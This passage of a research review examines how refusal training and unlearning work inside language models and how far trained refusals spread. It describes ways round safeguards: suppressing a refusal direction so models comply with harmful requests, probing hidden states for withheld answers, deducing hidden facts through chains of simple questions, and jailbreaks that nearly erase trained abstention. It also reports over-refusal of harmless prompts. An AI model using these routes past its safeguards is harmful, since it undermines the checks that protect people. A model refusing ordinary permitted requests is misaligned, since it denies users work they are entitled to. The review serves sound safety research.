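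The researchers also wove each person's facts into a short, encyclopedia-style biography. When they then tried to remove only some of a person's facts, most scores were close to 0.5, so the unlearning was barely selective. Choosing whole people to forget, so that no biography mixed facts to remove with facts to keep, raised the scores by 0.02 to 0.13. Writing each biography as a list of separate sentences raised them by 0.09 to 0.14, even though the researchers were again trying to remove only some of each person's facts.

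The facts and their logical relations were the same in both kinds of biography, so this part of the spillover came from how the models had learned the facts. The models learned them through further training, and it is unclear whether the result holds for facts learned in the original training. If it does, isolating one detail of a life story the model has read mostly as continuous prose will be harder than isolating an entry from a table.

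### Deductions the model doesn't make

Deep unlearning assumes a questioner who can make every deduction. Models often can't, even when they know all the premises. The simplest case is failing to reverse a learned fact. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 correctly answered questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79% of the time, but only 33% of the reverse questions, which give the parent and ask for the child. Models do make the reversal when the original statement is in the prompt, so the difficulty is in recalling from the weights a fact learned in the other direction.

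If a model has learned only that Ana's mother is Beth, it may never have been able to say who Beth's child is, so a developer would not need to suppress that answer. If it has learned both directions, suppressing one may leave the other. Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) tested this in *GONE* by unlearning facts from Wikidata in Llama 3 8B Instruct, training only on direct questions. With NPO, the score for forgetting, where 1 means completely forgotten, was 0.635 on direct questions, 0.406 on questions that required several facts, and only 0.209 on reversed questions.

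Dahal and colleagues also propose a method that suppresses the target while training the model on the ordinary answers to ten neighbouring questions. It scored 1.000 on both direct and multi-step questions but 0.725 on reversed ones, some of which the model still answered. It was also worse than NPO at preserving facts meant to stay, scoring 0.698 to NPO's 0.938.

Two-hop questions are a further difficulty. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some, the training text also combined facts, for instance by giving the birthday of a person's friend without naming the friend. For the rest, it contained only separate facts.

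Without the combined text, a model could correctly answer up to 97% of single-fact questions about the second group but only 1% to 2% of two-hop questions. None of the nine kinds of combined text changed that. For the first group, accuracy reached 76% on two-hop questions left out of the final round of training. This may not be reasoning, since the models had read combined statements about these people. Karmim and colleagues think the models learned associations specific to each person rather than a general way of joining facts. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed near zero for both groups.

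In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on the internals of a small transformer. They trained it on abstract facts and some combinations of them. The model could answer questions that required new combinations if the fact needed for the second step had already been used as a second step in training. Otherwise it failed, however well it knew the fact.

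The reason seems to be the order of the layers. To answer "Who is the wife of Ana's father?", the model identifies Carl in its lower layers and must then look up his wife in its upper layers. But when the model learned "Carl's wife is Beth" as a single fact, the lower layers did the lookup, and the upper layers only had to turn the result into a word. By the time the model has identified Carl, it has passed the layers that can look up his wife. When Zhang and colleagues redesigned the model so that information went through the same layers twice, it could answer all the types of combination it had failed on.

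This limit isn't universal. The star-graph models of Noroozizadeh and colleagues answered questions spanning up to ten links, including on paths whose links they had seen only one at a time. But those models had trained on many complete paths of the same kind, in a graph with only one type of link. Karmim and colleagues also leave open whether large models get enough practice from ordinary text, which often mentions related facts together.

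Size alone may not give a model the ability to combine facts. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with up to 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens of text and gave them a two-hop puzzle whose facts were all in the prompt. Three sentences gave people's birth years, and three more each gave another person the same birth year as one of them. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. The 8-billion-weight transformers were right about 50% of the time, and lost most of their advantage over guessing when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

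The puzzle supplied its own facts, so poor memory doesn't explain the failure. But Allen-Zhu tested the models before the later training that teaches them to follow instructions or reason, so the result doesn't describe the chatbots people use.

### Written reasoning

Models combine separately learned facts much more easily when they write down the intermediate step. In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans taught Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o fictional facts in separate documents. The models could combine the facts when they reasoned in writing, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

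Zhang and colleagues' account suggests why writing out the intermediate step helps. Once the model has written "Ana's father is Carl", it reads the name as part of its input and processes it from the lowest layer up. The rest of the problem is then an ordinary single-fact question about Carl. Writing the step down therefore helps a standard transformer in roughly the same way that the second pass helped the redesigned one.

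A test that requires an immediate answer can therefore make a fact seem better hidden than it is. A model that refuses to name Ana's mother and also fails on "Who is the wife of Ana's father?" may answer the second question correctly once it is allowed to reason. Refusal training would then have to make the model respond to the conclusion it reaches as well as the question it was asked. This is possible in principle, since the name appears in the model's reasoning before the final answer, but the training would need examples in which the model reaches the forbidden fact indirectly.

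### Inference from scattered documents

During training, models can also infer a fact that no document states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained a model on documents that gave the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. Models trained only on the results of coin flips could determine whether a coin was biased.

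This is consistent with the failures on two-hop questions, because the tasks are different. A two-hop question requires the model to join two stored facts while it is answering. With the unnamed city, the model makes the inference gradually, as training adjusts its weights. Thousands of training examples all push it towards the same hidden fact, because treating the code as another name for Paris makes every distance easier to predict.

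Treutlein and colleagues found that models' ability to work out unstated facts from their training data is unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complex patterns. Where it works, filtering out every document that states a fact won't necessarily keep the fact out of the model. A model that has read enough about Ana's family might associate her with Beth even if no text calls Beth her mother. A list of the documents also doesn't show which facts a developer needs to hide.

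### Implication is not ability

There are three separate questions: whether the remaining facts imply the removed one, whether a model can work it out from them, and whether a user can. The first depends only on the facts and the rules. The second depends on what the model was trained to do and whether it can write out its reasoning. The third depends on which facts the user can get, from the model or elsewhere, and whether they know what to ask. For example, someone who has never heard of Dan won't ask who his mother is, but a family friend may need only one answer to work out the removed fact.

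A model that is poor at two-hop questions therefore gives little protection, because a user can ask two simple questions instead. Refusal training hasn't necessarily failed when a fact can be deduced, since the model itself may still decline to name Ana's mother, even at the end of a long chain of reasoning.

In the family example, the model would have to refuse every question on one of the cuts to stop a user from deducing the removed fact. That could be too many refusals to protect a home address or a mother's name, which the user may find elsewhere. A developer might accept them to protect a step in making a weapon, but would first have to find the deductions that reveal that step.

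## What refusal training changes inside the model

Refusal training could make a fact harder for the model to retrieve, or it could change only whether the model states what it retrieves. In the second case, the shared storage that makes it hard to edit one fact without changing others would matter much less.

### Stored facts before and after training

Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant, and it includes teaching the model to refuse. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after post-training, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. For each, the study used the base model, a version trained further only on example responses, and the finished assistant.

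The researchers used a variant of causal tracing to locate facts. They had the model judge whether a statement such as "The city of Seattle is in France" was true or false. They then replaced one of the model's hidden states with the corresponding one from "The city of Paris is in France" and measured how far the judgement moved towards "true". They repeated this for every token and layer to map where the replacement changed the judgement.

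The maps for the Llama base model and the finished assistant were almost identical, with a correlation of at least 0.98 for each of seven sets of statements. The sets covered cities, comparisons of numbers, Spanish translations and facts taken from post-training data. The correlation probably overstates their similarity, because the researchers set all values in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps. This made the maps agree automatically wherever both effects were weak. At individual points, the maps still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

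Du and colleagues also copied hidden states between the base model and the post-trained model. States from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training therefore kept the old representations of facts usable and added new ones.

The assistants were allowed to state all of these facts, and post-training teaches much more than refusal. The comparison shows that a model can learn to refuse without a general rearrangement of its knowledge, but not what happens to a fact it has learned to withhold.

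### Predicting refused answers from a neutral sentence

In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman studied the withheld content itself. They chose attributes that models often decline to give, such as the average IQ of a country's population or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. They tested Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 2B and Yi 6B on countries, occupations, political figures and invented names. They also obtained the answers each model would give if it didn't refuse.

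They then gave the model a sentence that asked for nothing, such as "This document describes France", and recorded the hidden state of the last token at every layer. A linear probe predicted the refused answer as a weighted sum of the numbers in that hidden state. Writing *h* for the hidden state of entity *i* and *y* for the model's answer, the probe's weights *w* are those that minimise:

$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot h_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

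The last term penalises large weights. A hidden state has thousands of numbers, so a probe without the penalty could fit any set of a few hundred answers exactly. The researchers scored each probe on entities left out of its training.

For Gemma 2 9B, the correlation between predicted and actual answers was around 0.7 for most attributes, which means the predictions account for about half of the variation in the answers. For some attributes it was above 0.9. The smaller models did worse, though many of their correlations were still around 0.6. Countries gave the best results on average, and the correlation for a country's average IQ exceeded 0.8 in all three models. Since the sentence didn't mention the attribute, the model must have produced the relevant information while processing the name, much as it does with other facts about a subject.

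Shrivastava and Holtzman next trained probes on the base models, which answer such questions without refusing, and applied them unchanged to the hidden states of the post-trained models. For many attributes, the base-model probe predicted the refused answers about as well as a probe trained on the post-trained model. This is stronger evidence than the first result, because a base-model probe should stop working if post-training has erased the information or encoded it differently. Transfer was best for countries. It often failed for political figures and invented names, but in many of those cases the probe trained on the post-trained model had also done badly.

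The last experiment tested whether the probes agree with the model's judgements on a related task. The researchers had each model compare up to 15,000 pairs of entities, for example by naming the occupation with more women. From these choices, they calculated a score *s* for each entity using the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}}$$

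In Gemma 2 9B, the rank correlation between these scores and the probe's predictions was above 0.7 for two attributes of occupations, the percentage of women and average IQ. Base-model probes had also worked best for these attributes, so agreement was probably weaker for other attributes. The models usually refuse such comparisons too, so the experiment doesn't show that the information influences answers they give freely, such as career advice, as the researchers worry it might.

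### What the probes may be reading

Many of these attributes are contested or impossible to measure reliably, and Shrivastava and Holtzman don't claim to know their true values. The probes learned to predict the model's own answers, so a correlation of 0.7 measures how predictable those answers are, not how much the model knows. Predicting a rough number is also easier than recovering an exact fact. An estimate that is off by a few points still raises the correlation, but a probe for Ana's mother has to pick out "Beth" from thousands of names.

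A probe may also be detecting a different attribute, one that the model gives without refusing. Suppose a model gives each country's income per person but refuses to give average IQ, and estimates of average IQ have a correlation of 0.8 with income. A probe that detects only income would then reach 0.8, even if the model stores nothing about IQ. An outsider with access to the hidden states could still predict the refused answer, but there would be no separate refused fact for training to erase or preserve. One check would be whether the probe still works among countries with similar incomes. The problem is clearest with invented names. The model can't store facts about people who don't exist, so a successful probe could only be detecting associations with the name.

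The reported scores are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever layer did best. Some answers may also be partly improvised. For one type of prompt, the correlation usually rose by more than 0.1 when the researchers took hidden states from the prompts that had produced the answers instead of from the neutral sentence. This suggests that those prompts added something to the answers that wasn't there when the model only read the name.

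A cleaner test would be to teach a model facts that nothing else predicts, such as invented telephone numbers, train it to refuse to reveal them, and then look for them with probes. The existing evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that refusal training often leaves a model's likely answer readable from its hidden states.

### Content in the reasoning but not the answer

When a model writes out its reasoning, readers can compare it with the answer without a probe. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, made this comparison for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose public interface returned both the reasoning and the answer. In February and March 2025, they asked it in Mandarin to comment on 646 topics drawn from articles that the Chinese authorities had suppressed. For comparison, they added 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the 2021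 blockage of the Suez Canal.

The system refused outright on only 12 topics (1.9%), returning an error message or an empty reply. For another 72 topics (about 11%), the reasoning contained at least one keyword from the topic but the answer contained none. This never happened with the comparison topics. It was most common for topics about the legal system, politics and history, and didn't occur for those about technology or the environment.

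The keywords came from the question, so finding them in the reasoning shows only that the model stayed on the subject, not that the reasoning contained facts the answer withheld. For more direct evidence, Qiu and colleagues passed the reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 is built, and treated its reply as the expected answer. Words such as "objective", "data" and "transparency" often appeared in the expected answer but not in the actual one. Some of these differences may reflect how the two models write.

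The audit doesn't establish what caused the omissions. Qiu and colleagues mention the original training data, later training and a filter outside the model as possible sources. The error messages appear to come from a filter, while an answer that changes the subject could come from any of the three. If training caused the omissions, DeepSeek-R1 is a deployed example of a model that mentions a subject in its reasoning and then omits it from its answer, but if a filter caused them, the audit provides little evidence about refusal training.

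A fact can also leak through the model's written reasoning. A model that declines to name Ana's mother may already have written "Beth" while working out how to reply. To keep the name from users, the developer would have to train the model to leave it out of the reasoning too, or hide the reasoning.

### A new direction for refusing

If the facts stay in place, post-training must change something else to make the model refuse. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) traced refusals in several chat models to a single direction in each model's hidden states, a vector that separates the requests the model refuses from those it answers. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless requests, and suppressing it made them comply with harmful ones. The same vector had these effects on requests about many subjects, which suggests that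 the decision to refuse is at least partly separate from the content of the request.

Post-training seems to create most of the refusal direction. When Du and colleagues extracted a refusal direction from the Llama base model, it had very low cosine similarity to the finished assistant's. Adding the assistant's direction made the assistant refuse all 100 harmless test prompts, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8. Post-training seems to change the direction that separates true from false statements much less. Probes trained on the base model's hidden states recognised true statements in the assistant about as accurately as probes trained on the assistant itself, with differences of less than 4 percentage points.

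The refusal direction partly exists before refusal training, though. The base model already refused 21% of harmful requests, and its direction caused the version trained only on example responses to refuse 85% of the harmless prompts.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, followed the change through the training of OLMo-3 7B, an open model whose developer also publishes earlier versions. The cosine similarity between the refusal directions in the base model and the finished assistant was 0.155, about twice what unrelated directions would likely give but far from a match. The similarity hardly changed over the last part of the original training, so the base model wasn't gradually developing the assistant's direction.

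Representations of moral content, by contrast, formed during the original training, and their cosine similarity to the post-trained version was still 0.757. Suppressing the refusal direction also left the model's moral judgement score almost unchanged, at 0.73 compared with 0.75. Post-training mostly kept what the model already represented and added a way of refusing. The evidence on training history comes from one model in a single-author preprint, but it agrees with the results of Du and colleagues.

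### Subjects and reasons for refusing

Models refuse for many reasons, and a single direction may not cover them all. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crime, tasks the model can't perform and questions too incomplete to answer. For each category, they calculated a refusal direction from 32 prompts. These are some of the cosine similarities in Gemma 2 9B:

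| Categories compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Crime and hate speech | 0.92 |
| Crime and unqualified professional advice | 0.80 |
| Crime and unsupported tasks | 0.48 |
| Crime and incomplete questions | 0.40 |
| Wrongly refused harmless requests and incomplete questions | −0.06 |

The directions differ, though those for safety and policy refusals are similar to one another. Some of that similarity comes from the method, because the researchers measured ten of the directions against the same set of harmless prompts.

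To check whether the differences reflected what the prompts were about rather than why the model refused them, Joad and colleagues sorted the prompts into 18 subject areas. Each of the 11 categories included many subjects, and politics and law appeared in all of them, so subject alone couldn't explain the differences.

They then rewrote the prompts in a category to keep the subject but invite refusal for a different reason. They calculated a new direction from the rewritten prompts and added it to Gemma's hidden states while it responded to 50 harmful requests. One request was about the procedures for human taxidermy. Gemma originally refused because the practice is illegal, but with the new direction added, it replied that, as an AI, it couldn't perform such actions.

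When Joad and colleagues rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, the number of refusals that cited inability rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three of the reverse rewrites raised the number that cited safety from 26 to between 30 and 33, a small change for so few prompts, and two more produced no increase. On this evidence, the directions correspond more to the reason for refusing than to the subject of the prompt, though the researchers acknowledge that the effect is partial.

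At high strengths, almost any of the 11 directions made the models refuse most requests, whether harmful or harmless. The directions differed mainly in how they made the models explain the refusal. To see why their effects were so similar, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into thousands of simpler features. They listed the 1,000 features most strongly associated with each category of refusal in Gemma. Across the three layers they examined, any two lists for the same layer shared between 73% and 98% of their features.

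A refusal about Ana's mother would therefore probably use much of the same mechanism as a refusal about weapons. That overlap alone wouldn't cause spillover between the two. The model can still answer a question about Ana's father if the question doesn't activate the shared mechanism.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

One trigger for the mechanism is a sign that the request is harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined hidden states in three chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They looked at the last token of the user's request and the last token that the chat format adds between the request and the model's reply.

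When models mistakenly answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones, their hidden states at the end of the request still grouped by whether the request was harmful. By the last token before the reply, the hidden states grouped instead by whether the model was about to refuse. A model can therefore represent a request as harmless and refuse it anyway.

Zhao and colleagues then asked the models whether harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights", could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction to the hidden states tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". This suggests that the refusal direction does not represent harm.

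How separate the harm and refusal signals are depends on the layer and how they are measured. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B the harm and refusal directions are closely aligned in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found almost no alignment at any layer of a multilingual model, with cosine similarities of 0.10 or less. But it compared the harm direction with the change in hidden states that accompanies a refusal, which is different from the refusal direction in *HARC*. In the multilingual model, harm became detectable in the middle layers and the refusal appeared later. The harm signal was largely shared across English and several Indian languages.

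The label "harmfulness" also needs some caution. According to *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), a harm signal inside a model mixes a judgement of the request with a plan for the reply, and measuring how accurately the signal detects harmful requests can't distinguish the two. Some of what Zhao and colleagues measured at the end of the request could be an early plan to refuse. They probably measured more than that, because in the question about killing the lights, the harm direction led the model to say "Certainly" instead of refusing.

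Refusal may depend on only a small part of what a model represents about a request. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3 by swapping parts of the hidden states between 42 pairs of matched requests. The more moral content he swapped, the more the model's moral judgements changed, but its tendency to refuse stopped changing once he had swapped the equivalent of a single harm direction. About three-quarters of what drove refusals lay outside the moral content. In a similar check on Llama 3.1 8B, however, refusal depended on a broad range of moral content.

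### Signals for particular kinds of harm

It would be hard to train a model to refuse one harmful subject but not another if the model had only one general signal for harm. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, looked for more specific signals in versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen with 7 to 9 billion weights. They wrote pairs of similar prompts, such as a request for a plan to grow cannabis in a hidden indoor space and the same request for heirloom tomatoes. The set had 100 pairs for each of 11 categories of harm, and another 100 that covered all the categories together.

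The average difference between the harmful and harmless prompts in a category gives its harm direction, *v* with subscript *c*. The mixed set gives a general harm direction, *v* with subscript *g*. Park and colleagues removed the general part from each category's direction:

$$\tilde v_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat v_g)\,\hat v_g$$

The hat means the vector has been scaled to length 1. The remaining vector is at right angles to the general harm direction and contains only what is specific to the category.

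For some categories, the remainder still carried information about harm. When the researchers added the remainder for hate or adult content to the hidden states for harmless requests, all three models became much more likely to judge the requests harmful. Child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violations had smaller effects, and the other categories had little or none. The ranking of categories by effect was nearly the same in every model, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

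The effect on refusals was less consistent, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.80 between models. A signal can make a request seem harmful without making the model refuse it. In Qwen, the remainder for hate raised harm judgements by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of the requests. The remainder for illegal activity raised harm judgements by 5.1 points, and the model refused 7.1%.

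Most of the remainders strengthened the general harm signal in later layers, even though each was at right angles to general harm in the layer where the researchers added it. Keeping vectors at right angles in one layer therefore doesn't guarantee that they won't interfere with each other, because later layers can turn a specific signal into a general one.

The results show that models make finer distinctions than the one between harmful and harmless, and training could use these to make refusals more specific. But "privacy violation" covers far more than the name of Ana's mother. The experiment gives no evidence that a model already has a separate signal for each fact a developer might want to withhold.

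### What sets off a refusal

Wording can also trigger a refusal. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports that adding text with harmful wording to prompts made eight models refuse more often. Counteracting the text's effect along each model's refusal direction removed 41% to 92% of the increase, while shifts of the same size in random directions changed the refusal rate by at most 2 percentage points. The added text increased refusals largely by moving the models' hidden states towards refusal.

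Whether a new refusal spreads should therefore depend on which features of a question training connects to the refusal mechanism. Suppose a question scores one point if it is about Ana and another if it asks for someone's mother, and the model refuses when the total is above a threshold:

| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| Who is Ana's mother? | 2 |
| Who is Ana's father? | 1 |
| Who is Dan's mother? | 1 |
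| What is the longest river in Africa? | 0 |

If the training examples contain only refusals to name Ana's mother and ordinary answers about rivers, any threshold between 0 and 2 fits them. With a threshold of 0.5, the model would refuse every question about Ana or about anyone's mother. Adding ordinary answers about Ana's father and Dan's mother rules out every threshold below 1. A threshold of 1.5 then isolates the fact, even though the questions overlap as much as before.

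In this example, the spillover comes from the choice of training examples, so better examples can remove it unless the features that control refusal are the same for both questions. If the refusal mechanism detects only that a question is about Ana's family, questions about her mother and her father get the same score, and no threshold separates them. Training would first have to make the mechanism respond to a more specific feature. This is plausible because a model can tell the two questions apart when it retrieves the answers, but the narrow harm cue in OLMo-3 suggests that refusal doesn't automatically use everything the model represents.

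For refusal, overlap between the representations that trigger it therefore matters more than whether two facts share storage or imply each other. Shared storage may still have an indirect effect, because refusal training changes weights that the model also uses for other purposes, and a hidden state that holds many facts about Ana could become part of the trigger. The experiments on refusal directions and harm signals examined broad categories of request, and none trained a model to refuse a single fact, so they give clearer evidence of where a refusal takes effect than of how narrow it can be.

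Logical implication affects leakage instead. In the example, "Who is Carl's wife?" scores zero because it mentions neither Ana nor anyone's mother, so the model still answers "Beth". This leaks the name of Ana's mother to anyone who knows that Carl is Ana's father.

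## How far a refusal trained on one topic spreads

If a new refusal spreads to questions that share the features it depends on, how far it spreads should vary with the training examples as well as the topic. Vasisht and colleagues' SELECT benchmark measures this spread using harmless concepts such as rivers. Developers don't normally train models to refuse questions about rivers, so almost any refusal must come from the technique being tested.

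### The SELECT benchmark

Vasisht and colleagues took their concepts from the YAGO database. They started with products, people, places, organisations and creative works, and followed the database's "is a" links down up to six levels. This gave them 394 concepts, from broad ones such as people to individual examples such as the Nile. They made another 156 by combining two concepts, as in "books about people" or "dumping plastics in rivers". They used GPT-4o to write questions about each concept, including nearly 15,000 for testing.

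The abstention rate is the share of questions about the target concept that the model refuses. Generalisation is the share it refuses about narrower concepts, and specificity is the share it answers about broader and sibling concepts. A model that refused perfectly on rivers would score 100% on all three.

Vasisht and colleagues compared five techniques:

- A plain instruction in the prompt tells the model to refuse questions about the concept and answer all others.
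- A longer prompt adds six worked examples, three of them ordinary answers about parent and sibling concepts, and asks the model to reason before it replies.
- Conditional steering checks whether the model's hidden states indicate a question about the concept and, if so, adds a refusal vector to them.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on 320 refusals and 1,600 ordinary answers.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the fine-tuned model further on pairs of responses, one of which is preferable.

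Steering and training need access to the model's internals, so the researchers tried them only on the four open models. Each cell gives abstention, generalisation and specificity, in per cent:

| Technique | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 25 / 6 / 98 | 90 / 50 / 92 | 97 / 73 / 79 | 97 / 88 / 49 | 37 / 20 / 96 | 98 / 69 / 95 |
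| Instruction with examples | 99 / 98 / 23 | 96 / 65 / 81 | 97 / 84 / 69 | 76 / 41 / 95 | 96 / 71 / 87 | 100 / 80 / 95 |
| Conditional steering | 82 / 53 / 91 | 80 / 63 / 84 | 98 / 69 / 79 | 90 / 57 / 91 | – | – |
| Fine-tuning | 86 / 78 / 71 | 90 / 85 / 59 | 82 / 76 / 70 | 88 / 78 / 78 | – | – |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | 74 / 53 / 85 | 49 / 30 / 90 | 70 / 67 / 76 | 59 / 34 / 90 | – | – |

### Leakage to narrower concepts

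The refusal rate exceeded 80% in 16 of the 24 combinations of technique and model. On concepts narrower than the target, it was 19 percentage points lower on average. The gap was 7 points for fine-tuning, 17 for fine-tuning with DPO, and 21 to 26 for prompting and steering. With Llama 3.1, prompted and steered refusals were also 20 to 60 points less frequent for concepts five levels below the target than for those one level below.

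Ignorance of the hierarchy could account for only about 35% of this leakage. Vasisht and colleagues measured this by asking the models whether each narrower concept was an instance or type of the broader one. In the other cases, a model could confirm, for example, that the Nile is a river and still answer questions about it after being told to refuse questions about rivers. Edited models showed a similar gap when they failed to apply a new fact to its consequences.

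The small gap for fine-tuning isn't clear evidence that training generalises better than prompting, because the fine-tuned models had practised the kind of refusal that the generalisation score measures. Half of the questions in their refusal examples were about narrower concepts. Only two of the six examples in the longer prompt were about narrower concepts, and the plain instruction had no examples.

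All the techniques were also vulnerable to jailbreaks. The researchers tried ten known jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 for 30 of the concepts and reported the worst results. Abstention fell from about 80% to 0.3% for the fine-tuned model and from 97% to 67% for the longer prompt, which held up best. None of the techniques included training against jailbreaks, so the results are weak evidence of how well a more determined defense would work.

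### Spillover to related concepts

Fine-tuned models refused many questions they should have answered. Across the four open models, they refused an average of 31% of questions about broader and sibling concepts, compared with 14% for steered models. With the longer prompt, the average was 33%, mainly because Gemma 2 2B refused 77% of those questions. Mistral refused only 5% with the same kind of prompt.

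How hard a concept was to refuse depended heavily on the technique. When Vasisht and colleagues ranked the concepts by how well each technique worked on them, most pairs of techniques had correlations below 0.5. The correlations were higher for similar techniques, at 0.67 for the two kinds of prompt and 0.61 for the two kinds of training. Rankings could also correlate strongly across models under the same technique, as they did for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 9B with the longer prompt (0.81 for abstention). Vasisht and colleagues therefore found little sign that some concepts are inherently hard to separate from their neighbours, since such concepts should be hard to separate under every technique.

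Narrower targets caused more spillover. In Llama 3.1, abstention was about 7 points higher for concepts at the fifth level of the hierarchy than for those at the first, but specificity was lower. One likely reason is that the siblings of a narrow concept resemble it more closely, as oceans resemble rivers more than places resemble people. The way SELECT counts spillover may also contribute, because some of the refusals that lower specificity may be reasonable. For example, a question about bodies of water can be hard to answer without mentioning rivers.

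In SELECT, the combined concepts are the closest thing to a single fact. A model that refuses to discuss bodies of water in England should still discuss England and bodies of water in Africa, so its refusal has to depend on both concepts together. Refusing to name Ana's mother is similar, because the model should still answer other questions about Ana and about other people's mothers.

Specificity was 5 to 29 points lower for combined concepts than for single ones, depending on the technique and model. Fine-tuned models did worst, refusing 52% of the related questions on average, while steered models refused 36%. One half of the combination often seemed to be enough to trigger a refusal, as with the model in the scoring example whose threshold was too low.

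Including more ordinary answers about each half in the fine-tuning data might have prevented some of this. Vasisht and colleagues say only that their ordinary answers came from outside the target's branch of the hierarchy, so few of them may have been about the target's closest neighbours.

### Words and meaning

A refusal can also spread through shared words. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, examined this by splitting example refusals into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary exchanges and 256 harmful requests, varying only the responses to the harmful requests.

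They then used XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, like "How do I blow up a balloon?" Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of them after training on full refusals and 71% after training on rationales alone. The version trained on rationales still refused nearly all the harmful requests in two other benchmarks, answering 2% in one and 6% in the other. The version trained on full refusals answered 2% in each.

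The repeated opening seemed to matter more than the apology. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale, the share of XSTest prompts answered fell from 71% to 44%. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of one raised the share from 39% to 55%. Training may easily link a fixed opening to alarming words. The researchers checked by hand which part of each prompt most influenced the start of the model's reply. With full refusals, that part was an isolated risky word in 61% of the XSTest prompts they inspected, compared with none with rationales alone.

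To test the association directly, they chose five words and trained five versions of the model on the same 256 harmful requests. In each version, only responses to requests containing one chosen word began with a refusal statement, which was about 51 of the 256. The rest contained only a rationale. Kim and Kim then asked each model 50 harmless questions containing each word. These are the percentages it answered:

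| Word linked to the refusal statement | "Drug" questions | "Kill" questions | "Money" questions | "Steal" questions | "Shoot" questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 82 | 60 | 64 | 88 |
| Drug | 70 | 86 | 42 | 70 | 88 |
| Kill | 80 | 76 | 42 | 64 | 88 |
| Money | 86 | 80 | 36 | 64 | 88 |
| Steal | 86 | 84 | 42 | 52 | 90 |
| Shoot | 80 | 80 | 42 | 64 | 72 |

For each word, the model answered related questions least often when the statement was linked to that word. The effect was narrow except on questions about money. The model's answer rate on those fell 18 points even when the statement was linked to a different word, and only another 6 points when it was linked to "money". These differences rest on few questions, since each question is worth two points and the drop for "kill" amounts to three questions.

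Training can therefore teach a model to refuse requests with one feature while mostly not refusing requests with other alarming features. But the feature here was a word, and the test questions were harmless. A model trained to refuse questions containing "mother" would also refuse harmless questions about other people's mothers, and could still answer "Who gave birth to Ana?"

Rationales that named the requested action gave better results than generic ones. After training on the specific rationales, Llama 3.1 answered 80% of the XSTest prompts, compared with 66% after training on rationales that referred only to "such a request". Explaining what was wrong with each request seems to have made the model rely less on alarming words as a cue to refuse.

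### From one kind of harm to others

Refusals of harmful requests can spread across subjects that have little in common except harm. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to answer factual questions about politics but refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 such requests, paired with refusals the model had written when told to refuse.

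After training only on political requests, the model's refusal rate for political manipulation rose from 9% to 85%. Unsafe responses on three general benchmarks of harmful requests also fell, from 26% to 0.1%. But refusals of harmless requests on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. Much of the apparent gain in safety may therefore have come from the model becoming more likely to refuse anything that looked dangerous, and López-Ávila and colleagues say they can't separate this effect from a real improvement in safety.

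Changing fewer weights can reduce false refusals, but the refusal can still spread beyond its topic. In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) looked for the weights that most affected whether a model refused requests in one category, such as crime. They trained one copy of the model to refuse those requests and another to comply, changing only the selected weights, which were less than 5% of the total. They then added the difference between the two copies' weights to the original model.

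In Llama 3.1 8B, the edit for crime raised the refusal rate for criminal requests from 42% to 84%, but raised the rate for harmless prompts only from 1.2% to 2.6%. Similar training that didn't select weights raised the rate for criminal requests to 86%, but also made the model refuse 15.4% of harmless prompts. These figures aren't comparable with the 74% on XSTest, because its prompts are meant to sound dangerous.

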